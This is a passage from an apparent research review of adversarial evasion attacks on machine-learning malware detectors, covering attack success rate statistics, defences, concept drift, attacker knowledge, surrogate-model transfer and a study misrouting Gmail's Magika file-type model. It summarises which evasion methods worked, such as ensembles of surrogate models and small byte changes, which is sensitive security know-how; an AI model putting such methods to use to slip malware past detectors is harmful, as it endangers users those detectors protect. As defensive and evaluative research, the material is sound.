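For 3 escapes in 54, the interval runs from about 2% to 15%. For 30 escapes in 541, the size of the largest shared set, the observed rate is almost the same, but the interval narrows to about 4% to 8%. Even if no file had escaped in September, the interval would reach 6.6%, so an ASR of zero on 54 files doesn't show that a detector is immune.

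These intervals assume that each file escapes detection independently of the others. Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but programs from the same malware family often share code and may well escape together. If so, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

On 54 files, the average ASRs of MalGuise (clean) and MalGuise (adv), 5.1% and 3.2%, correspond to about three and two escapes, so a single file could reverse the ranking. Averaging over the months only partly reduces this sensitivity. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, one more escape in September raises the five-month average by 0.37 points, compared with 0.08 points for one more in November. MalGuise (adv) had the lowest ASR in 12 of the 15 combinations of month and false-positive rate, which is better evidence for the ranking. But these are not 15 independent tests, because each month's three shared sets overlap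 and the same trained models were tested on all of them.

### What the defences did to ordinary detection

Li and colleagues measured d0 separately on all the unmodified test malware. The table gives the average over the five months and the three false-positive rates, along with the time needed to prepare each monthly update. The limits in brackets were used in training.

| Configuration | d0 | Change from undefended | Hours per update |
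|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.3% | – | 0.24 |
| DART (clean), 2/255 | 68.4% | −1.9 points | 0.71 |
| DART (adv), 2/255 | 66.6% | −3.7 points | 0.90 |
| DART (kl), 2/255 | 69.0% | −1.3 points | 1.08 |
| DART (clean), 8/255 | 58.8% | −11.5 points | 0.71 |
| DART (adv), 8/255 | 57.5% | −12.8 points | 0.90 |
| DART (kl), 8/255 | 60.1% | −10.2 points | 1.08 |
| MalGuise (clean) | 70.0% | −0.3 points | 0.76 |
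| MalGuise (adv) | 31.3% | −39.0 points | 18.40 |

The smaller losses are within the month-to-month variation, which has a standard deviation of 4 to 9 points. Training DART against the larger pixel changes lowers ordinary detection by at least 10 points on average, which is harder to attribute to that variation.

MalGuise (adv) is the extreme case. Its ASR was about 3%, but its ordinary detection fell by 32 to 44 percentage points, depending on the false-positive rate. Li and colleagues report this as "32–44%", which understates the relative loss, since a fall from 70.3% to 31.3% means the detector loses more than half of its detections. They attribute the loss to the disguised copies of older malware, which resembled neither ordinary malware nor the malware of the test months. Producing those copies also took most of the 18.4 hours, about 77 times as long as updating the undefended model.

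The threshold partly hides this kind of failure. A model that poorly separates malware from benign software can still meet a strict false-positive limit if the evaluator sets the threshold high enough, but it then flags only the malware it scores highest.

### The choice of reference detector

How much a defence improves robustness also depends on the detector it is added to. Yun and colleagues show this with an experiment on image classifiers, not security detectors. They took three classifiers that already had some training against attacks and gave each an add-on that checks for inconsistencies between a neural network's layers and flags images that seem to have been altered by an attacker. A classifier's robust accuracy on its own is the share of attacked images it labels correctly. With the add-on, attacked images that are flagged also count as handled, even if the classifier mislabels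 them.

| Robust accuracy alone | With the add-on | Gain | Largest possible gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.84% | 77.44% | 70.60 points | 93.16 points | 76% |
| 12.71% | 74.57% | 61.86 points | 87.29 points | 71% |
| 55.88% | 83.08% | 27.20 points | 44.12 points | 62% |

The same method raises robust accuracy by 70.60 points on the weakest classifier and 27.20 on the strongest, even though the strongest still ends up with the highest robust accuracy. Most of the difference arises because no add-on can gain more than 100% minus the starting robust accuracy. Dividing the gain by that limit gives the share of failures removed, which varies much less across classifiers.

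Overlap between the classifier and the add-on accounts for the rest. The add-on flagged about the same share of attacked images on the weakest and the strongest classifier, 72.13% and 73.03%. But on the strongest, it caught only 62% of the images that the classifier got wrong, because many of the images it flagged were ones the classifier had already labelled correctly. An add-on's detection rate measured alone therefore doesn't predict how much it will add to a system that already works fairly well.

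The same effect appears among malware detectors. Under the white-box attack at the smaller limit, DART (adv) had an ASR of 3.2%. That is 96.8 points lower than undefended AdvDA, which missed every attacked file, but 25.4 points lower than DART (clean), whose ASR averaged 28.6%. The MalGuise attack got only 12.9% of files past undefended AdvDA, so no defence of that model could lower the ASR by more than 12.9 points. The same attack got over 90% of files past MalConv, so a defence of MalConv could have lowered the ASR by about seven times as much.

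There is no standard reference detector. In 2020, *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* found it unclear which malware classifier was best for evaluating an attack. Almost any defence looks effective when compared with a very weak reference, so a useful reference should be a detector that someone might otherwise deploy, trained on the same data as the defended detector and kept equally up to date.

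*REPLICANT* (2026) shows why updating detectors matters. It followed malware detectors over time and compared adversarial training, in which a detector learns from disguised malware, with active learning, in which analysts label selected new samples and the detector retrains on them. The F1 scores below are averages over the test period, out of 100.

| Configuration | F1 on unmodified samples | ASR, white-box attack | ASR, black-box attack |
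|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training | 29.5 | near zero | near zero |

Adversarial training eliminates nearly all evasion whether the reference is the unprotected detector or the regularly updated one. It slightly improves ordinary performance relative to the unprotected detector, but its F1 is 20 points lower than the updated detector's. The second comparison is more relevant to anyone already running an updated detector. Combining adversarial training with regular updates improves ordinary performance over adversarial training alone but raises the ASR to about 20% under each attack.

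### The age of the test malware

These F1 scores are low partly because the detectors were trained on older samples. Malware and ordinary software both change, so these detectors catch less of the malware that appears later. This change, called concept drift, lowers d0 even when the evaluator runs no evasion attack.

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) measured how detection changed over time, using about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014. One of them, a LightGBM decision-tree model, detected 98.3% of malware in held-out apps from those two years, 49.5% on average in apps from 2016 and 2017, and 35.9% in apps from 2018 to 2025. These percentages are the model's d0, its detection rate without an attack. An attack can't lower detection by more than d0, so the largest drop it could cause also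 fell.

Part of this loss comes from the threshold. The false-positive rate also fell, from 2.69% to 1.30%, so a lower threshold would have recovered some detections at the original false-positive rate. It could not have recovered all of them, because the model had become worse at telling malicious apps from benign ones. The probability that a random malicious app scored higher than a random benign one fell from 99.6% to 78.0%. Results also varied widely from year to year. Nobody updated the model for up to eleven years, so the experiment measures how far d0 can fall without updates, not how far it would fall for a maintained product.

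The decline can be mild over shorter periods. *AsmRAG* (2026) divided its test files by date and found that the F1 score of an EMBER detector fell from 0.948 for mid-2023 to 0.905 for the second half of 2024. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) found no steady trend in detection at a fixed threshold over nine months. Other kinds of detector also decline. *DRIFT* (2026) used data up to 2025 to test three models that recognise domain names that malware generates automatically, and all three missed far more of these names as the gap between training and test years widened.

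An average detection rate can also hide which malware a detector misses. In the Windows data used by *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's samples. The detector caught 70% to 96% of this malware and 97% to 99% of malware from known families. Over the last two months, it caught 99.5% of all malware when retrained monthly and 96.2% when never retrained. Two evaluators can therefore start from different values of d0 if they test the same detector on different months, or on the same month but with different update schedules.

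The source of the malware can matter as much as its date. The nine-month test that found no steady decline used malware from one collection. At the same thresholds, about half of the malicious files from SOREL-20M, another large collection of Windows malware, went undetected before anyone had disguised them.

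## What the attacker knows about the model

The threshold and the test malware determine how much a detector catches before an attack. How much it catches afterwards depends on how well the attacker can predict which changes will lower a file's score, which takes some knowledge of the model. Two tests of the same detector, with the same malware, threshold and permitted changes, can therefore give very different attack success rates if the attackers know different amounts about the model.

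### Five levels of knowledge

An attacker who has the exact parameters can run the detector on a private computer, score as many modified files as time allows, and send only one that already passes. If the detector is a neural network, this attacker can also compute its gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes. The attacker can use the gradient to rank all possible small changes without trying each one. Decision trees have no useful gradient because their scores change in steps, but Demontis and colleagues point out that an attacker can take gradients from another kind of model trained to stand in for the trees.

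An attacker who has the architecture and training code but not the parameters can train surrogate models of the same design. The surrogates will differ from the target because each training run starts from random values and takes the data in random order. The attacker can compute exact scores and gradients on the surrogates, but can only assume that the target responds similarly.

An attacker who knows only the feature set must also guess the learning algorithm. The surrogate might be a linear model and the target a neural network, but both take the same file properties as input. Demontis and colleagues assume this level of knowledge in their transfer tests. Yang and colleagues observe that surrogates in earlier malware attacks also used the target's features, and usually differed from the target only in architecture or training set size. They also cite evidence that knowing the features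 matters for success, which means that the attacker in many published "black-box" results already has valuable knowledge.

Answers to queries can supplement any of these levels. If the detector returns a score, the attacker can see whether a change helped and by how much. In principle, an attacker could estimate the gradient by altering one feature at a time, but the EMBER2024 model has 2,568 features, so a single estimate would take that many queries. *EXE-Bench* allowed 500 per file. If the detector returns only a verdict, the attacker learns less, because the output doesn't change until the file crosses the threshold.

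An attacker who knows only the task can try evasion techniques that have worked elsewhere or train a surrogate model on guessed features, but cannot check the result before sending it. Carlini (2021) placed malware detection near this level, describing a setting where the attacker has almost no query access and knows neither the features nor the model.

### How much a surrogate helps

*REPLICANT* compares attackers whose surrogates resemble the target to different degrees. Each attacker could submit a modified Android app to the target up to 20 times and saw only the verdict. The surrogates and targets were trained on different apps. In the matched tests, the surrogate and the target had the same model type, features and training period. The full set of 1,764 pairings also includes surrogates that differed from the target in at least one of these. The table gives the average ASR of five attacks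 that were allowed to make the same kinds of changes.

| Attack | Matched surrogate | All pairings |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% |
| APG | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Random changes | 62.6% | 59.4% |

In the last row, an attacker who picked changes at random, with 20 tries and no guidance from a surrogate's scores, got about 60% of the malware past the detectors. Most of the success of the older attacks therefore came from the permitted changes and the repeated tries. APG, which picks the changes that lower the surrogate's score most, beat random choice by 15 points with a matched surrogate and by 6 across all pairings. EvadeDroid, which keeps only changes that lower the surrogate's score, beat random choice by 7 points with a matched surrogate but did about 3 points worse on average across all pairings, so using a poor surrogate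 can be less effective than using none.

REPLICANT's own attack learns a general strategy on the surrogate, then applies it separately to each file, using the target's verdicts. Its attack success rate was 82% higher, in relative terms, than that of reusing files that had already evaded the surrogate.

Transfer is weaker still when two detectors read entirely different properties of a file. In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman, Zhao and colleagues rewrote working Windows programs to evade one detector and tested them on two others. MalConv reads raw bytes. The random forest, a collection of decision trees, reads a subset of the EMBER features. The third, ssdeep, compares fingerprints of a file's chunks with those of known malware and is not a learned model. Each cell gives the detection rate before and after the rewriting.

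| Detector attacked | Tested on MalConv | Tested on random forest | Tested on ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 80.1% → 38.2% | 77.1% → 73.8% | 100% → 97.1% |
| Random forest | 84.3% → 84.3% | 60.1% → 46.3% | 100% → 95.8% |
| ssdeep | 80.7% → 81.0% | 84.8% → 74.8% | 100% → 16.5% |

The starting detection rates differ between rows because the rewriting tool could process a different set of files for each attack. Among the detectors that an attack did not target, the largest drop is 10 points, and MalConv's detection rate does not drop at all. These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The attack on MalConv stopped as soon as MalConv classified a file as benign, which leaves the file's score just below the threshold. Demontis and colleagues note that attacks transfer better when they push a sample's score well past the surrogate's threshold. The 100% baseline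 of ssdeep is artificial because its database contained the malware being tested.

### A formula for transfer

Demontis and colleagues derived an expression for how much an attack prepared on a surrogate model will raise the target's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For a malicious file, they use the negative of the detector's score as the loss, so the loss rises by as much as the score falls. The file escapes detection when the loss rises by more than the file's margin, which is how far its original score was above the detection threshold.

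Let x be the file's features, δ the change the attacker makes to them, and g the gradient of the target's loss at x. For a small change, the target's loss is approximately

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + δ · g,

where the dot product δ · g multiplies each feature's change by its entry in the gradient and adds up the results. The attacker does not know g and uses the surrogate's gradient, s, in its place. If the total change can have a length of at most ε, measured as ordinary straight-line distance, the change that raises the surrogate's loss most points along s:

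δ = ε × s / ‖s‖,

where ‖s‖ is the length of s. Putting this change into the approximation for the target gives

loss increase = ε × (s · g) / ‖s‖ = ε × ‖g‖ × cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. The factor cos φ, called the alignment, is 1 when both gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An attacker with white-box access uses g itself, which makes the alignment 1 and the loss increase ε × ‖g‖. Within the approximation, no attacker can do better.

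Suppose an evaluator attacks two detectors, P and Q, trained with the same algorithm, and sets ε to 1.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the target's gradient | 4 | 1 |
| Alignment with the surrogate | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Loss increase in a transfer attack | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Loss increase with white-box access | 4 | 1 |

Under a transfer attack, P is only slightly weaker than Q. With white-box access, the attack moves P's score four times as far as Q's. Take a malicious file with a margin of 2 on both detectors. The transfer attack fails on both, so a paper that included only this test would report that both detectors catch the file. A white-box attacker easily gets it past P but still fails on Q.

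The formula also shows two ways a defence can reduce the loss increase under transfer, which a transfer test cannot distinguish. A defence can shrink the target's gradient, which protects against every attacker who relies on it, or reduce the alignment, which protects only against attackers who lack the parameters. If the owner of P retrained it so that its alignment with the surrogate fell from 0.3 to 0.15, the loss increase under transfer would drop to 0.6, lower than Q's, while the white-box figure could stay at 4.

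Demontis and colleagues tested these predictions on handwritten digits and Android malware. In the malware tests, they attacked 1,000 apps, adding up to 30 features to each, with the detector's false-positive rate set at 0.5%. They trained two versions of each type of classifier, one with strong regularisation, a training penalty that keeps the model simple. The simpler version had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. Attacks built on better-aligned surrogates also came closer to the white-box result. However, gradient sizes can be compared only between models trained with the same algorithm. Among the digit classifiers, logistic regression had the largest gradient but was not the most vulnerable.

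### Variability of the surrogate's loss

The formula takes the surrogate as given, but an attacker has to train one, and a different sample of training data would have produced a different surrogate. Demontis and colleagues therefore define a third quantity, the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given attacked input:

V = average of (loss²) − (average loss)²,

where both averages run over surrogates trained on different samples from the same population. When V is large, the best-looking change on one surrogate may exploit a quirk of that model, and neither another surrogate nor the target need have the same quirk.

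Simple, strongly regularised surrogates had a lower V, and attacks built on them transferred better on average, for both digits and Android malware. Those attacks also needed larger changes. A tiny change may reach a weak spot in a complex surrogate, but that weak spot is less likely to exist in the target. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) reports a similar pattern in malware detection, where attacks that did better with white-box access to a model tended to transfer worse. An attack's white-box success on the surrogate therefore doesn't reliably predict its success on the target.

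### Where the approximation fails

The straight-line approximation is exact for linear models and good for others when the change is small or the model's output curves gently. Changes to programs are often large. Adding a permission to an Android app, for instance, moves its feature from 0 straight to 1, and the gradient at 0 may be a poor guide to the effect of that jump. The attacker may also be unable to follow the gradient, such as when doing so would mean removing something the malware needs. The derivation does not cover decision trees. Demontis and colleagues found that random forests were easy to fool on digits, where the attack altered almost every pixel slightly, and much more robust on Android apps, where it altered only a few features.

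The white-box bound assumes an attacker who finds the best permitted change, but a real search may stall at a change that no small step improves. The attacker can then sometimes find a better change by following the gradient of a smooth surrogate instead of the target's own. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that some defences appeared robust only because their gradients misled standard attacks. Its attacks, designed to get around this problem, broke seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. A measured white-box ASR is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case. If a transfer attack under the same limits achieves a higher ASR on the same model, the white-box attack was too weak to serve as a worst case.

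### Gmail's file-type router

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested attackers with several levels of knowledge against a model in commercial use. The model, Magika, is a neural network that Gmail uses to identify an attachment's type, such as PDF or JavaScript, and route it to a malware scanner built for that type. In almost all the experiments, an attack succeeds when Magika assigns the wrong type, so the success rates measure misrouting rather than evasion of a malware classifier. The 1,130 test files were ten of each of the 113 types Magika recognised, not a collection of malware.

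Google had published Magika's code and parameters, and Gmail ran the same parameters, so anyone could mount a white-box attack. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. An attacker who could change any of those bytes misrouted about 90% of the files with five changes and nearly all with ten. When Nasr and colleagues restricted the attack to bytes that can change without breaking the file, changing 13 bytes gave a 90% success rate in seven common formats.

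They next examined what Gmail would gain by keeping part of the model secret. For each part, they trained surrogate models using the information that remained public, then tried attacks developed on those surrogates against the real model.

| What the attacker lacks | Attack from one surrogate | Attack from many surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters | 35% success with ten changed bytes | Approaches the white-box result |
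| The parameters and exact architecture | Lower than with the same architecture | Improves, without a guarantee of success |
| The parameters and the position of the bytes read | Much lower than with the same positions | Above 90% with enough surrogates |

In the first row, the surrogate has the target's architecture and similar training data, but a different random seed and data order. A new seed should not make a model harder to fool for someone who has its parameters, so the fall from 90% or more to 35% comes from the attacker knowing less about the model. A company that retrained its model, kept the new parameters private and tested it with one surrogate could report a large gain in robustness without having improved the model.

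That gain shrinks as the attacker trains more surrogates. Nasr and colleagues' ensemble attack searches for a change that raises the average loss over all the surrogates, and even one additional surrogate helped noticeably. The analysis by Demontis and colleagues suggests why. If each surrogate has its own quirks, averaging cancels many of them and leaves the weaknesses that models of this design share, which the target probably has too.

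For the second row, Nasr and colleagues varied the number and size of the network's layers and kept only surrogates that were at least 95% accurate. For the third, they shifted the segments of the file that the target reads by up to a few hundred bytes and hid the positions from the attacker. To succeed, the attacker needed ensembles of up to 4,096 surrogates. An attacker who could also query the target needed less computation, because the target's answers narrowed down the likely positions. If a secret has a limited number of plausible values, keeping it from the attacker only increases the work the attack takes.

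Nasr and colleagues also tried a defence called similarity unpairing, which trains the public model so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. This directly lowers the alignment in the formula. It weakened attacks that used only the public model, but attackers who trained more models the same way recovered much of their success.

The defence that Gmail deployed trains the network to classify scrambled bytes. It scrambles them in blocks of 16 by applying one round of AES, a standard encryption method, with a secret key. An attacker with 512 surrogate models, each trained with a different key, had to change 50 bytes to reach a 20% success rate. More rounds of encryption would have reduced the network's accuracy too much.

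The 20% figure applies to an attacker without the key. Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker with full access or a large query budget could still succeed, and that changing many bytes at random also causes errors. In the formula's terms, they showed that the defence lowers alignment, but not that it shrinks the target's gradient. The 20% and the original 90% come from different models facing different attackers.

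Misrouting is also only one step towards delivering malware. These tests counted any wrong type as a success, and an attacker who needs a particular wrong type has a harder task. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) reports an image test in which attacks transferred over 80% of the time when any wrong class counted and 56% when it had to be a chosen one. A misrouted file may meet other defences. Gmail blocked files with the extension ".exe" and appeared to send files named ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classified them.

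To show that the whole system could fail, Nasr and colleagues took one malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect. They removed its extension and altered it to mislead both Magika and older file-type tools, and Gmail delivered it to another of their accounts. This proves that the attack was possible, but one file is not enough to estimate a rate. The study did not measure how much malware Gmail catches with or without the attack, so it gives neither d0 nor d1 for the system.

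### Which attacker to assume

Researchers disagree about which of these levels a robustness test should assume. Some test the worst case, arguing that secrets leak and a defence should not depend on them. *REPLICANT* gives another reason to grant full access when testing a hardened detector. If the attacker lacks access, a low ASR does not show whether the detector is robust or the attacker merely failed to find its weaknesses. Detectors P and Q illustrate the problem.

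Miller and colleagues object to requiring white-box tests. They argue that in sensitive settings, only an insider could know everything about a defence, and that companies have other ways to stop insiders. They also doubt that any defence could meet the standard, and note that even an insider cannot fully predict a defence with a random element. They prefer to assume an intermediate attacker, who knows the classifier but not the extra detector that watches for manipulated inputs. In image tests they describe, at most about 13% of such an attacker's attacks both fooled the classifier and escaped the detector, compared with at most about 25% for an attacker who also knew the detector.

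Others argue from how attackers behave. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, 2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They also obtained about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 on which a commercial phishing detector had been uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and the few they examined more closely used tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their expertise and needed 320 and 608 queries.

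*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, also found that researchers often assume attackers have information they would rarely have in practice, though all six attack types it considered could apply in industry. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) concludes that many such threats are too unlikely, or too easily handled by other means, to justify using a robust model, though it identifies cases that do. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders have neither gradients nor query access, and that the practical threat is simple changes made without feedback. It bases this partly on the work of Apruzzese and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence.

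The evidence about real attackers is suggestive but limited. The phishing pages came from those the detector had classified with low confidence, so they would not include any attack that made it confidently classify a page as legitimate. When Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Attackers who never compute gradients can still know a lot about the model and often succeed. Someone with a copy of the model can try random changes on it offline until one works, and Nasr and colleagues describe such an attacker as a variant of their own. In the *REPLICANT* tests, random changes and 20 verdicts got most of the malware through. The finding that real attackers use simple methods is mainly evidence about whether they use gradients, which is a separate question from whether they have the model's parameters.

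The Gmail case supports the worst-case view on the first question. The deployed parameters were public, so an attacker could get white-box access without a leak or an insider. Carlini, who in 2021 had described malware detection as a setting where the attacker knows almost nothing, worked on the Gmail study. The experiments also show that keeping some details secret gives little protection. Attackers with enough surrogate models overcame private parameters, a private architecture and private reading positions to varying degrees.

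The other camp can point out that the attackers were researchers, several of them from Google itself, and that fooling Magika was useful only if they first got around file extensions, signatures and older file-type tools. Nasr and colleagues accept that real attackers have rarely used gradients against production systems. Their deployed defence also fits Apruzzese and colleagues' view that a defence can be worthwhile even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge. They do not claim that it withstands someone with the key, and Gmail adopted it because it makes attacks through the public model much harder.

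The defence now has to keep only a single key secret, which is easier to guard than a published design. But the network was trained on data scrambled with that key, so Google would have to retrain it if the key leaked.

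## What the attacker's training data adds

Nasr and colleagues could train close copies of Gmail's model because their training data resembled Google's. Many papers say that the attacker has a surrogate but not which files it was trained on. Those files may be the target's own training set or have nothing in common with it.

### Five sources of data for a surrogate

Training a detector sets a boundary between benign and malicious examples. The training examples largely determine the boundary's position where they are dense, but where they are sparse, it depends on the learning algorithm and chance. Two detectors therefore tend to agree on inputs that resemble examples in both training sets and to differ elsewhere.

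A hypothetical detector with one feature illustrates the effect. It scores how random a file's contents look, from 0 to 1, and flags every file that scores above a boundary. The boundary is halfway between the scores of the most random benign file and the least random malicious file in the training set. In this example, the target detector's boundary is 0.65.

| Surrogate's training data | Most random benign file | Least random malicious file | Surrogate's boundary |
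|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own data | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Half of the target's data | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Other files from the same source | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| An independent collection | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Files labelled by the target | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

An attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's own data reproduces the decision boundary exactly here, though in a neural network a different random initialization would shift it. An attacker with half the data may lack the examples closest to the boundary. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, warn that an attack can then exploit gaps that exist only in the surrogate's data.

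If the attacker trains on different files from the same source as the defender's, the two training sets differ randomly, and the differences are largest for rare kinds of file. An independent collection adds systematic differences because it contains different malware families and ordinary programs, and its makers may have labelled them by a different rule. Labelling rules can differ even between papers that use the same collection. Using the Drebin collection of Android apps, Suciu and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least two of ten antivirus engines flagged it, while Demontis and colleagues required at least five.

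The target's labels show the attacker how the target classifies samples, including those it gets wrong, so the surrogate can copy its mistakes. The attacker needs query access to get these labels.

Suppose the attacker takes a malicious file that measures 0.85 and lowers the value until the surrogate passes it. With half of the target's training data, the attacker stops just below 0.67, and the target still flags the file. Lowering the value by another 0.03 would have evaded both. With the independent collection, the attacker stops just below 0.80 and would have had to lower the value by another 0.15 to evade the target. An attacker with a poorer surrogate can therefore still evade the target by going well past the surrogate's boundary. In a detector with thousands of features, the attacker may also change the file in the wrong direction, which corresponds to low alignment in the transfer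 formula.

### The FAIL model

Suciu and colleagues proposed a way to state such assumptions separately. Their FAIL model describes an attacker along four dimensions:

- **Features:** which of the detector's features the attacker knows.
- **Algorithm:** what the attacker knows of the learning method, including the model's design and parameters.
- **Instances:** which labelled training examples the attacker has.
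- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

The model separates knowing which features a detector uses from being able to change them. An attacker might know that a malware detector uses a reputation score but be unable to alter it. An attacker can also change a feature without knowing that the detector uses it, as when adding content to a file changes its byte counts.

For the instances dimension, an evaluator has to say whether the attacker has all, part or none of the training set, and whether the available examples are enough to train a good classifier. Suciu and colleagues give the example of a commercial malware detector whose architecture is publicly known but whose training data, from customers' machines, is proprietary. A reader could not tell from the label "black-box" that the attacker knows the architecture but lacks the training data.

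### An evasion test on handwritten digits

Suciu and colleagues tested how much each kind of knowledge matters by attacking a neural network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.95% accuracy. They used JSMA, which alters the pixels that most strongly push the model towards a chosen wrong digit. They made 100 attempts in each setting and measured success on both the attacker's own model and the target, which they call the victim.

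| What the attacker has | Success on own model | Success on victim |
|---|---|---|
| White-box access | 80% | 80% |
| A network with one hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| A network with half as many neurons in its fully connected layers | 82% | 20% |
| 70% of the victim's training images | 93% | 18% |
| 80% of the victim's training images and some new ones | 90% | 18% |

An attacker who tested only on the surrogate would badly overestimate how well the attack works on the target. The widest gap, 99% success on the surrogate against 10% on the target, came from a change of architecture rather than missing training data.

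The experiment by Suciu and colleagues can't separate the effect of having less training data from the effect of not having the victim's exact parameters, so it doesn't fully support their conclusion that success declines sharply when the attacker has fewer of the victim's training examples. The white-box attacker works on the victim itself, while the attacker with 70% of the images has to train a new network, whose parameters would differ even if the data were identical. The experiment doesn't include a surrogate with the victim's architecture, all of its training data and a new random start, which would help separate the two effects.

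The amount of data used to train the surrogate hardly changed the attackers' success rate, which was 18% with 35,000 images, 18% with 45,000 and 19% with 50,000. With 100 attempts, a rate of 18% has a 95% interval of about 12% to 27%, so the fall from 80% is real, but the small differences between these surrogates are within sampling error. Most of the fall probably came from having to retrain at all. In the Gmail study, success also fell when only the random seed and the order of the data changed, which is consistent with this explanation.

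Limiting the features an attacker could see, or its leverage (the features it could alter), could weaken the attack more. Attackers who saw only the central part of each image succeeded on the victim model 3% or 7% of the time, depending on how much of the border was missing. An attacker who could alter only 18% of the image succeeded 4% of the time. Success rose to 34% when the attacker could alter 41% of the image, and matched the white-box result at 62%.

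The same paper's tests on Android malware compare training data more clearly, although they used poisoning instead of evasion. In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants examples in the detector's training data, here to make it pass one particular malicious app. The attack succeeded 50% of the time when the attacker had all of the victim's training data. It succeeded 27% of the time with 8,514 of the victim's training apps and 21% with the same number of other apps from the same distribution, so having the victim's actual examples added six percentage points. With 43,865 other apps, the attack succeeded 29% of the time.

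Overlap may matter more for poisoning than for evasion. The planted apps imitate existing benign ones, and Suciu and colleagues found that these planted apps depend on particular examples already in the victim's training set. The six points are therefore a poor estimate of how much overlap matters for evasion.

### Transfer from a fifth of the data

Demontis and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about data, that an attacker can fool most of the classifiers they tested with a small amount of similar data and almost no knowledge of the model. They trained classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines, using 5,900 images for the targets and a different 5,900 for the surrogates. The attacker made no queries. When they cut the surrogate data to 20%, or 1,180 images, attacks built on simple, strongly regularised surrogates still caused similar error rates in the targets.

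The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The 20% result comes from comparing one surrogate with another, while the fall from 80% to 18% comes from comparing white-box access with a surrogate. When Suciu and colleagues varied only the surrogate's data, they also saw almost no change. This doesn't explain why transfer was so poor in one experiment and so effective in the other.

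One likely reason is the confidence of the attack. Demontis and colleagues push each input as far past the surrogate's boundary as the budget allows. JSMA, in its usual form, stops once the model outputs the chosen digit, so a small difference between the surrogate's boundary and the target's can make the attack fail. Malware tests give this explanation mixed support. Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, used the MAB tool, which first finds an evasive file and then removes unnecessary changes. Antivirus products detected the untrimmed files less often than the trimmed ones, as the confidence explanation predicts, but stand-alone models detected the untrimmed files more often.

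Model complexity may also contribute. A strongly regularised surrogate changes little when its training sample changes, so a smaller sample can be enough. The smaller networks in the FAIL test did no better, with success rates of 10% and 20% on the victim, but they had fewer layers or neurons rather than stronger regularisation, so they don't directly test the effect of regularisation.

Suciu and colleagues suggest that earlier work found success rates above 80% because it used data augmentation, which creates extra training examples from existing ones. Rigaki and Garcia describe one such method, in which the attacker derives synthetic images from a few real ones and has the target label them. Those labels would make the surrogate a closer copy of the target, but the attacker has to query the target to get them. Augmentation can't explain the 20% result, because those surrogates were trained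 only on real images with their original labels.

The tasks also differed, because an eight in a two-class test can be misread only as a nine, whereas JSMA had to produce a specific one of the nine wrong digits. In Miller and colleagues' image test, fewer attacks transferred when they had to produce a chosen wrong class, which suggests that this difference matters.

Neither paper varied these factors one at a time, so the results don't show how much each contributed. A malware detector has only two classes, so the eights and nines are the closer comparison. Demontis and colleagues report that their Android malware tests confirmed their main findings.

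### Quality and quantity of data

An attacker benefits separately from having more data and from having data that resembles the target's. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a systematic survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, classifies attacks by both. It also records whether the attacker can query the target and how much each answer reveals.

Suya and colleagues classify the attacker's data by quality and quantity. Quality is whether the data has no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the target's data. Quantity is whether there is enough to train a useful model. An attacker may have a few images of exactly the right kind or millions of only roughly the right kind. If the attacker downloads a ready-made model, Suya and colleagues judge quality by the data used to train that model, even if the attacker has no data.

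Overlap here is between distributions, not sets of files, so "complete overlap" covers both an attacker who has the target's training files and one who has fresh samples from the same source. The FAIL model distinguishes between these two attackers, which is necessary for measuring how much the files themselves help the attacker.

Most transfer attacks in the survey assume that the attacker's data completely overlaps with the target model's training data. Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for an attacker who has plenty of data but little or no overlap, although they think this situation is common in practice. A malware author with a large private collection of programs could well be in this position. Suya and colleagues also note that studies seldom vary how much data the attacker has.

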